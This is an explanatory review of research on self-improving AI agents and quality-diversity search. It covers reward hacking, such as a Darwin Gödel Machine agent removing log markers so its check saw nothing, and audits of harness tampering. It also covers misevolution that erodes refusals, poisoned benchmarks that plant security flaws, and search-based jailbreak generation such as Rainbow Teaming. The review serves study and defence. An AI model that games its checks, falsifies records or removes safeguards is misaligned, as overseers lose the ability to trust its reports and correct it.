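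Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in *FML-bench*, a set of 18 machine-learning research tasks published in May. They compared six research agents that used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, with 100 experiments per run and three runs per task. The score is the improvement over the existing code, as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible results. The most complex agent, The AI Scientist v2, searches a tree of ideas in four stages. It scored 0.193, while Autoresearch, a plain hill climber, scored 0.192. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, scored 0.151.

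Despite the near tie, the two methods' scores differed widely on some tasks. On one that involves learning from unlabelled images, the hill climber scored 0.003 and the tree search 0.113. On a privacy task, the hill climber led 0.575 to 0.482. When Zou and colleagues grouped the tasks by how often edits led to an improvement, the hill climber ranked first where improvements were common and sixth where they were rare.

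Variety alone didn't predict success. OpenEvolve produced the most distinct kinds of code for its number of experiments, but all of it stayed close to the starting program. Across all 324 runs, this kind of variety had almost no correlation with the final result (0.012). Runs that moved further from the starting program did slightly better (a correlation of 0.115). The maze experiments had a similar problem with descriptors.

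Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts as a hill climber and, once progress stalls, searches in parallel from several of its best candidates. It scored 0.208, the highest of the seven. The lead is small, and they designed the agent after seeing how the others had done on the same 18 tasks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

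## What happens when the search exploits its score?

Retesting a candidate on new questions exposes a lucky score but may not expose a flaw in the scoring, because a candidate that exploits the flaw can score well every time. Raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure is called objective hacking, or reward hacking.

The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find such a flaw. Suppose one mutation in 1,000 happens to exploit it. The chance that at least one of n independent mutations does so is

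1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

or about 1% for 10 mutations, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Someone who tries ten versions by hand will probably never come across the flaw. A search that makes 1,000 probably will, and if the exploit gives the highest score, the search will keep that candidate and copy it. A real search may get there sooner, because a mutation that goes partway towards an exploit can score slightly higher and become a parent.

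An imperfect score doesn't always lead to hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives as its simplest example a score that is too high by the same amount for every candidate. It still ranks them correctly, so selection does no harm. Errors are dangerous when they favour bad candidates that the search can reach, and a single small edit may be enough to reach one.

### Before language models

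Researchers in evolutionary computing have dealt with this problem for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of searches that surprised the people running them. It notes that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the researcher wanted.

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or a snake-like motion. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them speed without the coordinated joints that walking requires. Some added a somersault to travel further.

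Another case involved GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them. It scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the test gave that candidate and all the others perfect scores.

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, the system tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to do these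 only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

Selection alone made these organisms behave in a way that looks like deception, although they didn't know they were being tested. The collection contains selected anecdotes, so it can't show how often searches exploit their scores, but Lehman and colleagues think such exploitation is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers.

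### The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score

Unlike Ofria's organisms, a language model can read an instruction not to tamper with a test. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, such an instruction didn't prevent tampering.

The experiment was meant to fix a fault in the system's agents. When the input grew very long, the model behind them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, shows a log the model had invented in which every test of a program passed. The log then became part of the model's input, so the model continued as if its code had passed.

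Zhang and colleagues changed the score to reward agents that avoided imitating tool calls. The harness put markers in its log whenever it ran a tool, so if those markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent tried three SWE-bench tasks and could earn two points on each, one for showing no imitation and another for also using tools in every call to the model. The agents could not see the checking code while they edited themselves, and they had instructions not to change the markers.

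In the run of 150 iterations, agent 96 averaged 1.67 points through real progress. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool use, then tried various remedies, such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of edits, so a search that returned just its highest scorer would have returned this agent. But the second round had removed the markers from the log, so the check had nothing to detect, and the agent could still invent tool results.

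According to a comment in the edited code, the code uses a structured format instead of text markers. This reads like ordinary tidying, so the edit doesn't prove that the model meant to defeat the check. Hiding the checking code couldn't protect the markers, because the code that wrote them was part of the agent's own program. Zhang and colleagues found that agents hacked more often when they could also see the checking code, but don't report how much more often.

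### Flawed scores for prompts and harnesses

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), the GEPA method evolved prompts for three tasks with deliberately flawed scores:

- Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded giving that answer.
- Users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and the score rewarded agreeing with those who seemed to trust AI.
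- A model had to link words into a chain and criticise its own answer. The judge read the criticism too, so leaving it out could raise the score.

The evolved prompts generally increased hacking and lowered a separate measure of what the researchers wanted. But most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit in plain words, and removing those passages reduced the hacking and raised the separate measure. Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same model on the flawed scores with reinforcement learning. When the trained model hacked often, its written reasoning mentioned the exploit less consistently than the evolved prompts did.

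The models that wrote the prompts seemed reluctant to suggest exploits, so most runs included an instruction to look for them. This instruction raised the final score by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference was significant on only one of the three tasks. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when a search looks for flaws, but weaker evidence of how often an ordinary search would exploit them.

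Exploits also appear when nobody asks for them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running prompt searches at work. One search was meant to bring a model's ratings of code, from 1 to 5, closer to a set of reference ratings. A mutation replaced all the rating criteria with placeholder text. The model's replies no longer contained ratings, and the harness recorded each missing rating as a 3. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the model's original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search promoted the placeholder prompt.

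In another case, a new prompt copied a judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Some agents also found stored answers and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%. These are one engineer's reports from small sets of tests, so they show how such failures happen but not how common they are.

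*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that a harness evolved for writing secure code scored a perfect 100 on the 30 tasks used in the search, compared with 46.7 for the original harness. The paper calls the perfect score an artifact and warns that a safety score on the search's own tasks is not evidence of safety.

### What an archive preserves

When hill climbing accepts a candidate that exploits the score, it discards the legitimate candidate that it beat. An archive can keep both, but the search may still choose the exploiting candidate more often. Suppose the Darwin Gödel Machine has two agents that would each score 40% without exploits, neither has children, and an exploit raises one agent's score to 70%. The system's formula for choosing parents gives that agent a 77% chance of being picked next and the other agent 23%. The exploit will probably spread, but the search can still return to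 the agent without it.

A grid like the one in MAP-Elites limits the damage differently. An exploit can block better candidates in its own cell, but it doesn't affect other cells unless the same trick works in them too. Neither kind of archive helps if a candidate damages the shared test, as happened when GenProg's candidate deleted the answer files.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that selected a hack over a real program. Coding agents had to build whole programs, such as databases and compilers. They could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. In one run, the search produced a real C compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced, and selected, a program that looked up stored answers in a table of 2,900 lines. This program passed 97% of the visible tests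 and none of the hidden ones. The real compiler was still in the search's tree of earlier versions, so a person who noticed the problem could have gone back to it.

An archive also passes on faults, because each child starts as a copy of its parent. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to check the code changes from published runs of several systems for edits that inflate results, falsify records, exceed permissions or skip required steps.

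| System | Iterations with at least one suspect edit | Average number of suspect edits inherited or made by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | 84.6% | Not traceable |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| AFlow (evolves workflows) | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In the Hyperagents and Darwin Gödel Machine runs, which lasted 80 to 100 iterations, the final agent still contained some suspect edits from the first ten iterations. The AFlow runs lasted at most 20 iterations, so faults had less time to accumulate.

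The percentages probably overstate hacking. An edit can count as suspect even if it doesn't raise the score, and the auditor sometimes flags harmless edits. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If each of ten harmless edits in an iteration had a 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag that iteration 48% of the time. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because Wang and colleagues made the planted harmless edits resemble the bad ones.

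The archive's other advantage is its record of changes. Sakana AI credits this record with exposing the removal of the markers. A person can use it to find the edit that introduced an exploit, identify every agent descended from it and restart from an earlier version. The record has to be outside the agents' control, though. In the audit of the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% of the suspect edits affected how agents recorded results or other information. The archive is safer because agents cannot edit the code that sets its rules.

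### Does self-improvement have to increase hacking?

Measured rates of reward hacking don't support a rule that agents hack more with each generation, even if they inherit old exploits and become better programmers. In a small test of AIDE², the rate fell as the agent improved. The search selected agents by their scores on hidden data, so exploiting the visible score would not by itself have helped an agent get selected.

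SpecBench gives evidence about longer searches, although its agents improve other programs rather than themselves. Zhao and colleagues measure hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. This gap persisted with more search steps, growing late in the search under two of the three search methods and staying flatter under the third, the hill climber Autoresearch. But one coding agent, Codex, had its largest gap with Autoresearch, so the effect of a search method seems to depend on the agent.

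Stronger models had smaller gaps, even though strong and weak models passed nearly the same share of visible tests. Self-improvement could therefore reduce hacking if it makes an agent better at solving the whole task. But the gap at the 90th percentile (the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed) grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

Zhao and colleagues rarely found explicit exploits such as the table of stored answers, however. More often, the gap arose because an agent had written code that handled each feature separately and failed when a test combined them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. I would call that incomplete work rather than a deliberate exploit, but a search guided by the visible tests rewards both.

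Improving the visible tests doesn't always solve the problem either. Adding tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but richer tests widened the gap by 25 points on the C compiler task, where the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands.

The main opposing evidence is the audit of self-improving agents, in which the best agents accumulated suspect edits over long runs. But this count is cumulative, so it can rise even if new edits are no worse than earlier ones. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare the same self-improving search under an exploitable score and a protected one, measuring hacking in every generation.

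## Does self-modification weaken an agent's safety?

A search can make an agent less safe even if nobody tampers with the search and the agent never exploits its score. Suppose a coding agent refuses to write malicious software, and a search improves it on ordinary programming tasks. None of those tasks requires a refusal, so an agent that no longer refuses anything scores just as well as one that still does, and selection can't favour the safer one.

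Small losses can then add up along a line of descent. If 2% of edits happen to weaken an agent's refusals and no edit restores them, the chance that an agent has lost some caution after n edits is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

or about 18% for 10 edits and 64% for 50. The risk is higher if losing caution also raises the score. For example, an agent that stops to ask before deleting files may finish fewer tasks in the time allowed than one that goes ahead.

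Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of harmful change misevolution. They looked for it in four parts of an agent that can change: the model's weights, the agent's memory of earlier tasks, its tools, and its workflow (the order in which it calls the model and combines the answers).

### Four pathways to misevolution

In most of their tests, they gave an agent harmful requests before and after it had improved itself on harmless tasks. They also tried a simple remedy for each pathway. The table shows one result per pathway.

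| Pathway | System and model | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | Safe replies to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | An agent that adopts code from the internet, Qwen3-235B | Refusals to adopt malicious code | Not tested | 7.3% | 69.0% |
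| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Shao and colleagues gave 400 harmful requests to four Qwen models before and after Absolute Zero trained them on programming tasks they had invented themselves. The share of safe replies fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four. On a separate test of requests for malicious code, the smaller coding model's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%.

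The training tasks contained nothing harmful, so harmless data doesn't protect a model. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow, in that developers add it late and further training on almost anything can wear it away. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solutions did more damage than reinforcement learning. It reduced the smaller coding model's safe replies from 70.5% to 52.25%, while reinforcement learning reduced them to 63.5%.

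At least two of the four were base models, which developers haven't yet trained to refuse harmful requests, so they had less caution to lose. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a larger drop in models that had that training. After 500 steps of Absolute Zero or another self-training method, models from three families refused 70% to 75% of harmful requests, about 25 percentage points less than before.

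Further training on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour appears to have recovered most of the loss in safety, but the recovery was only 13 of the 400 requests in a single model, so some of it could be due to chance.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which trains itself to operate a computer. After this training, the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Some of this rise probably came from greater skill, because SEAgent also got much better at ordinary computer tasks. But the trained agent also carried out some harmful instructions that the original had refused.

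**Memory.** SE-Agent worked through 50 SWE-bench problems in three rounds and wrote notes on strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues put these notes in the prompt and asked the agent for malicious code. The weights hadn't changed, but refusals fell by 45 points, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack.

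Besides adding the notes, the later test's prompt told the agent to use its past strategies to help complete the current task, which could itself discourage a refusal. Instructing the agent to treat the notes as references and decide independently recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals without lowering its SWE-bench score.

An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. In another experiment, agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance received short records of past cases and their ratings. When one customer asked only about the exchange policy, the agent issued a refund because refunds had earned high ratings in the past. In one run with 40 cases, the number of unsafe responses ranged from 14 with GPT-5 to 39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the records, no model gave an unsafe response.

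The researchers wrote these records to make the bad action look successful, so the results show how easily a record can mislead a model, but not how often an agent would build one up by itself. One agent did so in a simulation of 100 customer requests. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 it was giving refunds far too freely.

**Tools.** An agent can write a tool for one task and reuse it where it is unsafe. In one example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, leaving ages and postcodes that could still identify patients. In a larger test, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 other pairs of tasks in which the second task needed more care than the first. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average.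 The test didn't include agents that wrote new code for every task, so it isn't clear how much of this came from reusing tools.

Another test measured whether agents would adopt software that contained hidden malicious code. None of the six models refused it more than 7.3% of the time. Telling the agent to check for safety first produced the largest improvement of any remedy, raising the best model's refusal rate to 69.0%.

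AFlow searched for a better workflow for programming problems. In the best one it found, the model writes three separate drafts and then picks one, a common way to raise accuracy. With this workflow, the agent refused far fewer requests for malicious code, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Shao and colleagues found that the picking step could select a more detailed draft even when that draft was more harmful.

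A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each draft is a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the picking step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The agent then refuses only if all three drafts are refusals:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

This is close to the measured 5.6%. Drafts from one model tend to be alike, so the close match is partly a coincidence. The calculation still explains how a step with no harmful content can remove most of an agent's refusals. Adding a line about safety to the picking step brought back about a quarter of the lost refusals.

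### Learning from harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the memory pathway in more depth, using seven models and two existing memory methods. Agent Workflow Memory turns a fixed set of past tasks into reusable procedures, while ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons as the agent works. In the main experiments, agents learned only from harmless tasks, such as using shopping sites or moving objects around a simulated house, and then received harmful requests.

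The table shows how often the agents carried out those requests with Agent Workflow Memory, averaged over the seven models.

| Test | Harmful tasks | Before learning | After learning | Rise for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (misuse of a web browser) | 100 | 47.1% | 59.0% | 6 to 14 points |
| Agent-SafetyBench (web tasks) | 657 | 48.8% | 52.2% | 1.8 to 6.7 points |
| SafeAgentBench (household dangers) | 269 | 22.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 to 11.9 points |

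The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and test, which can't plausibly be luck. Some of the individual rises could be, such as the six-task difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BrowserART.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to what the memory contains. Notes from harmless tasks describe how to get things done but almost never when to stop, so they make the agent more likely to act. Agents that retrieved more notes for each task also behaved less safely, even though every note was harmless.

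The content of ReasoningBank's notes weakened the models' safety more than the added prompt length did. To test whether a longer prompt alone would distract the models from their safety training, the researchers replaced the notes with general instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51% with the notes, but only to 38% with the instructions. The other four models in this comparison showed the same pattern.

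The researchers also read the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the agent had followed a procedure that was harmless in its original setting. In others, the agent had looked safe earlier only because it failed to give a usable answer, and it had mainly learned from the notes how to format its answer correctly. These made up at most 17% of the cases on BrowserART and between 18% and 39% on SafeAgentBench. Part of the measured loss of safety is therefore a gain in competence. The harm to users is the same, but developers would need a different remedy.

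A deployed agent will also meet harmful requests while it is learning. When Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals along with the harmless tasks, the rate of harmful behaviour rose much less. But the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too readily. Storing examples of harmful tasks that an agent had carried out made safety worse. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that write skill files. An agent can complete a task unsafely, save the method as a skill and then reuse it. In the paper's tests, a safeguard on writing and reusing skills stopped the unsafe behaviour from spreading.

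Safety did not recover with time either. In the longest run, one model learned from harmless tasks for more than 800 steps. Its rate of harmful behaviour rose from about 52% to just over 55% and never returned to its starting level.

*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had changed themselves with agents that hadn't. The self-changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 safety tests (32%), and the others failed 833 (24%). The benchmark is designed to find situations in which self-improvement leads to harm, so its cases aren't representative and the eight-point gap is not an estimate for ordinary use.

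### When someone poisons the benchmark

The tasks that guide a search often come from outside it, and whoever writes them can influence what the search selects. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a similar danger in compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs. A tampered compiler could insert a hidden flaw into every new version of itself, even if the new source code was clean.

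Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, asked whether the same could happen to coding agents that write their own successors. They played an attacker who controls only the benchmark, and tried to make a system evolve agents that write code with a particular security flaw and keep doing so on ordinary tasks that didn't call for it.

Researchers tested three systems. Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which rewrites the instructions in its own prompts, were both vulnerable without changes that helped the attack. The Darwin Gödel Machine was vulnerable only after the researchers altered one of its internal prompts. The original prompt's request for general improvements seems to have protected the system, although its developers didn't write it as a security measure.

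In the successful attacks, the evolved agents wrote the flaw into all 30 of their solutions to ordinary tasks, while agents that had evolved on a clean version of the benchmark never did. SICA's committee of language models, which reviews each proposed change, approved the harmful ones. In one run, the agent described the new behaviour as bad security practice, but the change stayed because it raised the score.

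Of the five kinds of flaw that Roesner and Kohno first tried in the attack, only one gave reliable results. The results also depended on the model. In the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, one of three models produced agents that used the flaw on ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided the flaw there but not in the other two systems.

Removing the poisoned benchmark didn't remove the flaw. Roesner and Kohno took a contaminated agent from each system and continued its evolution on clean tasks. The three agents still wrote the flaw into 28, 30 and 30 of their 30 solutions. A general security benchmark made almost no difference. The flaw didn't lower an agent's score on the clean tasks, so selection didn't favor agents without it, just as it doesn't favor agents that preserve refusals.

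The only benchmark that helped was one the researchers designed with knowledge of the flaw. It removed the contamination completely from Hyperagents. SICA's agent stopped writing the flaw on ordinary tasks but kept a weaker form of the harmful instruction. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine developed a safe tool but did not delete the unsafe one, and its agent still wrote the flaw into 8 of 30 solutions. In practice, a developer might not know that a benchmark was poisoned, let alone which flaw to look for.

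### Does this apply to searches with an archive?

Most of the agents in the misevolution studies don't search an archive of earlier agents. Absolute Zero repeats a fixed training loop, while SE-Agent, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank collect notes for a single agent. The studies are good evidence that training and memory can weaken safety, but only indirect evidence about open-ended search.

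AFlow comes closer to open-ended search because it searches a tree of earlier workflows and can return to any of them. Shao and colleagues found that selecting AFlow workflows for task success can sharply lower refusals. But they tested only the starting workflow and the best evolved one, so we don't know whether refusals also fell in other branches of the tree.

Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine keep archives. Roesner and Kohno's results show that an archive doesn't by itself prevent contamination, since Hyperagents was as vulnerable as SICA, which follows a single line of descent. Their clean runs are mildly reassuring, because ordinary evolution didn't introduce the flaw. But those runs lasted 12 generations at most, and the researchers looked for only one flaw in the agents' code. They didn't test whether the agents still refused harmful requests.

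An archive could slow the loss of safety. Because it branches, its best agent may have far fewer edits in its ancestry than the search has made in total. If each edit carries a 2% risk of weakening safety and the best agent after 80 iterations is ten edits from the start, that agent's risk is 18%, compared with 80% if all 80 edits formed one line. The archive may also contain an older agent that still refuses harmful requests, but the search can't select it for that reason unless something measures refusals.

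Inheritance can make an agent less safe, because descendants can keep their ancestors' faults, as the audit of harness tampering found. In searches where agents read each other's records, a bad idea could also spread from one branch to another.

Safety tests of archive-based systems are still rare. Liu and colleagues, who built the Mendel Gödel Machine, state that they didn't audit their evolved agents for safety and that inherited security problems may persist. A direct test would be to run the same search with and without an archive, using only harmless tasks, and measure refusals in every generation, but none of the studies described here did this.

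Recent surveys find similar gaps across the field. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found that most of the research concerns how harmful information enters an agent and how to block it immediately. It found little evidence on whether a repair also reaches an agent's descendants, or whether it lasts once the agent resumes evolving. Roesner and Kohno's continued runs provide some evidence, but they cover only three systems and one flaw.

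Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, divide an agent into five parts and its evolution into five stages, then rate the defences for each of the 25 combinations. They find no effective defence for 17 of them, inadequate defences for seven, and a partial defence for one. The part that redesigns the agent receives the worst rating at every stage, because the agent can rewrite any safety check inside it. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they apply less to a system that keeps its checks outside the editable code.

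*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists two further open problems. Nobody knows which safety properties will survive a long series of different updates, since an agent can lose its restraints while keeping its skills. There is also no reliable way to measure safety when the judge evolves along with the agent. If the judge becomes more lenient, safety scores could stay stable while the agent becomes less safe.

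## Can the same search find and repair a model's weaknesses?

Red teaming means looking for inputs that make a model behave badly, so that its developer can fix the problem before someone exploits it. People do this well but slowly. A language model can write attacks much faster, but a search that rewards only success tends to return many versions of one trick. Fixing that trick leaves the other weaknesses in place. Quality-diversity search suits red teaming because it looks for attacks that work and differ from one another.

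### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to red teaming. Its grid crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspelling, so the archive holds up to 100 prompts. One language model writes the mutations, a second is the target, and a third acts as judge.

1. The search picks a random prompt from the archive and chooses which cell the new prompt should fill. It favours cells where the current attack is weak.
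2. The mutator rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style. If the result is too similar to its parent, the search discards it.
3. The target replies to the new prompt.
4. The judge compares this reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt and decides which is more unsafe. It does so several times, with the order swapped, and the majority wins.
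5. The winning prompt keeps the cell.

This search picks a cell before generating a candidate, which stops the mutator from neglecting whole categories. Ordinary MAP-Elites instead measures a finished candidate to find its cell. The judge compares replies rather than scoring them because scores have a maximum, and prompts that reach it can't be ranked by score. Bradley and colleagues had a similar problem with their story judge.

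After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archived prompts drew unsafe replies from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% drew them from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 produced these figures, so they don't rely on the judge that steered the search. The targets were small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), reports that the method also helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

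The archive seems to have helped here. The search found fewer working attacks when it wrote every prompt from scratch, or when it mutated prompts only within their own cells. An attack that works for one risk can therefore be a starting point for finding an attack for another.

A full grid can still have little variety, because the same trick may work in many cells. Without the check for similarity between a prompt and its parent, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts shared far more of their wording, with a similarity score of 0.79 instead of 0.42.

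### Training on the weaknesses

Samvelyan and colleagues then tried to repair Llama 2 7B. They ran the search 15 times, had a larger model write safe refusals to the prompts from 12 of the resulting archives, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these 1,200 examples.

| Llama 2 7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, from the three held-out archives | 92% | 0.3% |
| Attacks that succeed, from a fresh search | 92% | 39% |
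| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by a model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The held-out prompts came from the same search against the same unrepaired model, so they closely resembled the training data. The fresh search is a better guide to the remaining risk, because a real attacker would also adapt to the repaired model. General ability hardly changed. However, none of these tests targets harmless requests that look like attacks, which a model trained only on refusals might also refuse.

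This experiment had no comparison with less varied training data, so it doesn't show that the repair needed a diverse archive. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) made that comparison on a different kind of target, a model that scores each step of a piece of reasoning. Developers use these scores to choose answers or train other models. Shihab and Afrin used MAP-Elites to look for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its score.

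The edits that worked added padding. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average score of u changes the overall average by

m/(k + m) · (u − r)

Adding four confident but empty checks that average 0.9 to four steps that average 0.7 raises the average score by 0.1, which can hide a wrong answer. Using the lowest step score instead of the average, which requires no training, cut successful edits from 44 to 1 in one test. On harder problems it cut them only from 41 to 19, though the score increases were much smaller.

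Fine-tuning on the exploits also worked. In a fresh attack on 54 other problems, the number with a successful exploit fell from eight to between two and four, but the worst exploit kept more than half its effect. Training on randomly generated exploits, or on only the strongest ones, did at least as well as training on the archive. All the exploits used for the repair were padding of one type, so the archive provided little variety.

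### Species instead of a grid

Later work has extended the method to stronger attackers and to agents. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains several attacker models and rewards each for producing the kind of attack requested. It reports a QD-score about 26% higher than earlier ways of training attackers, and 28% more coverage, on targets that included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the grid to agents that use tools, and distinguishes attacks that the agent completes fully from those it completes only partly.

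Both keep a grid of risks and styles that people wrote in advance. In January 2026, Shelar and Desell, in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, replaced the grid with species, which are groups of similar prompts that form during the search. The distance between two prompts is

0.7 × (difference in meaning) + 0.3 × (difference in the toxicity of the replies)

Each species has a leader, its highest-scoring prompt. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25. Otherwise it goes into a reserve pool and may later start a new species. Two prompts that differ by 0.2 in meaning and 0.5 in their replies are 0.29 apart, so they count as different kinds of attack even though they are similar in meaning. A species can hold up to 25 prompts, and the search stops breeding from a species once it stops improving.

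Over five runs, the most toxic reply scored about 0.73 out of 1 with species and 0.47 without, and the prompts found with species covered more topics. This early result hasn't held up well. It compared the two searches after the same number of generations. A June follow-up, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), also compared them after the same number of scored prompts. With 1,000 prompts per run, the species search reached about the same peak toxicity as the original search and RainbowPlus, a method that uses a grid. Which method found more variety depended on the measure, as RainbowPlus's best prompts were further apart in meaning, while the species search produced more separate clusters.

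In November, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, by Shelar and Desell, tested four ways of grouping prompts into species, with ten runs each. In all four, the highest-scoring prompts became less varied as the search went on, and having more species didn't reliably prevent this. One version produced a few huge species that mixed unrelated topics, because it linked prompts in chains and could connect two that had nothing in common through intermediate ones. With species, researchers don't have to list the risks, but they still have to decide what makes two prompts similar.

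### What a search for the worst case misses

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared MAP-Elites with PAIR and TAP, two methods that refine a prompt until it breaks the target model. Its grid has 625 cells, arranged by how indirect a request is and how much authority the user claims. Two judge models score each reply in ten categories of harm, and a cell counts as weak if its worst score is above 0.5. Each method had 15,000 queries.

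| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score, the same for all three methods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Weak cells found by PAIR | 291 | 73 | 0 |
| Weak cells found by TAP | 255 | 68 | 0 |
| Weak cells found by MAP-Elites | 370 | 146 | 0 |

Llama-3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B are equally unsafe when judged by their worst replies. But in the MAP-Elites archive, 94% of the cells filled for Llama were weak, compared with 64% for GPT-OSS. The archive also shows where the weak cells are, which a developer needs to know to fix them.

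An archive can also reveal a partial repair. Munshi and colleagues added a program that rewrote prompts according to safety principles before Llama received them. The worst score stayed at 1.00, but only 27% of the weak cells remained weak. The new search failed to reach most of the others, so they may not be safe.

The comparison between methods is biased towards MAP-Elites, because it counts cells on a grid that only MAP-Elites was designed to fill. On GPT-OSS, PAIR reached more cells but found half as many where the model was weak. Searching for variety also didn't help against GPT-5-Mini, which no method pushed above 0.50.

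### What a full archive can't guarantee

Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of cells repaired puts no limit on how severe the worst remaining cell can be. In a simulation with 576 cells of known severity, repairing 96% of them left a weakness 62% as severe as the original worst. A real grid also has no cell for kinds of attack that its designers never named.

The score also limits what a search can find. Munshi and colleagues found 370 weak cells in Llama with their judges but only 288 with a toxicity classifier. The classifier missed harmful content written in a neutral or technical tone. The species searches also rely on automatic moderation scores, so new species won't help them find harms those scores overlook.

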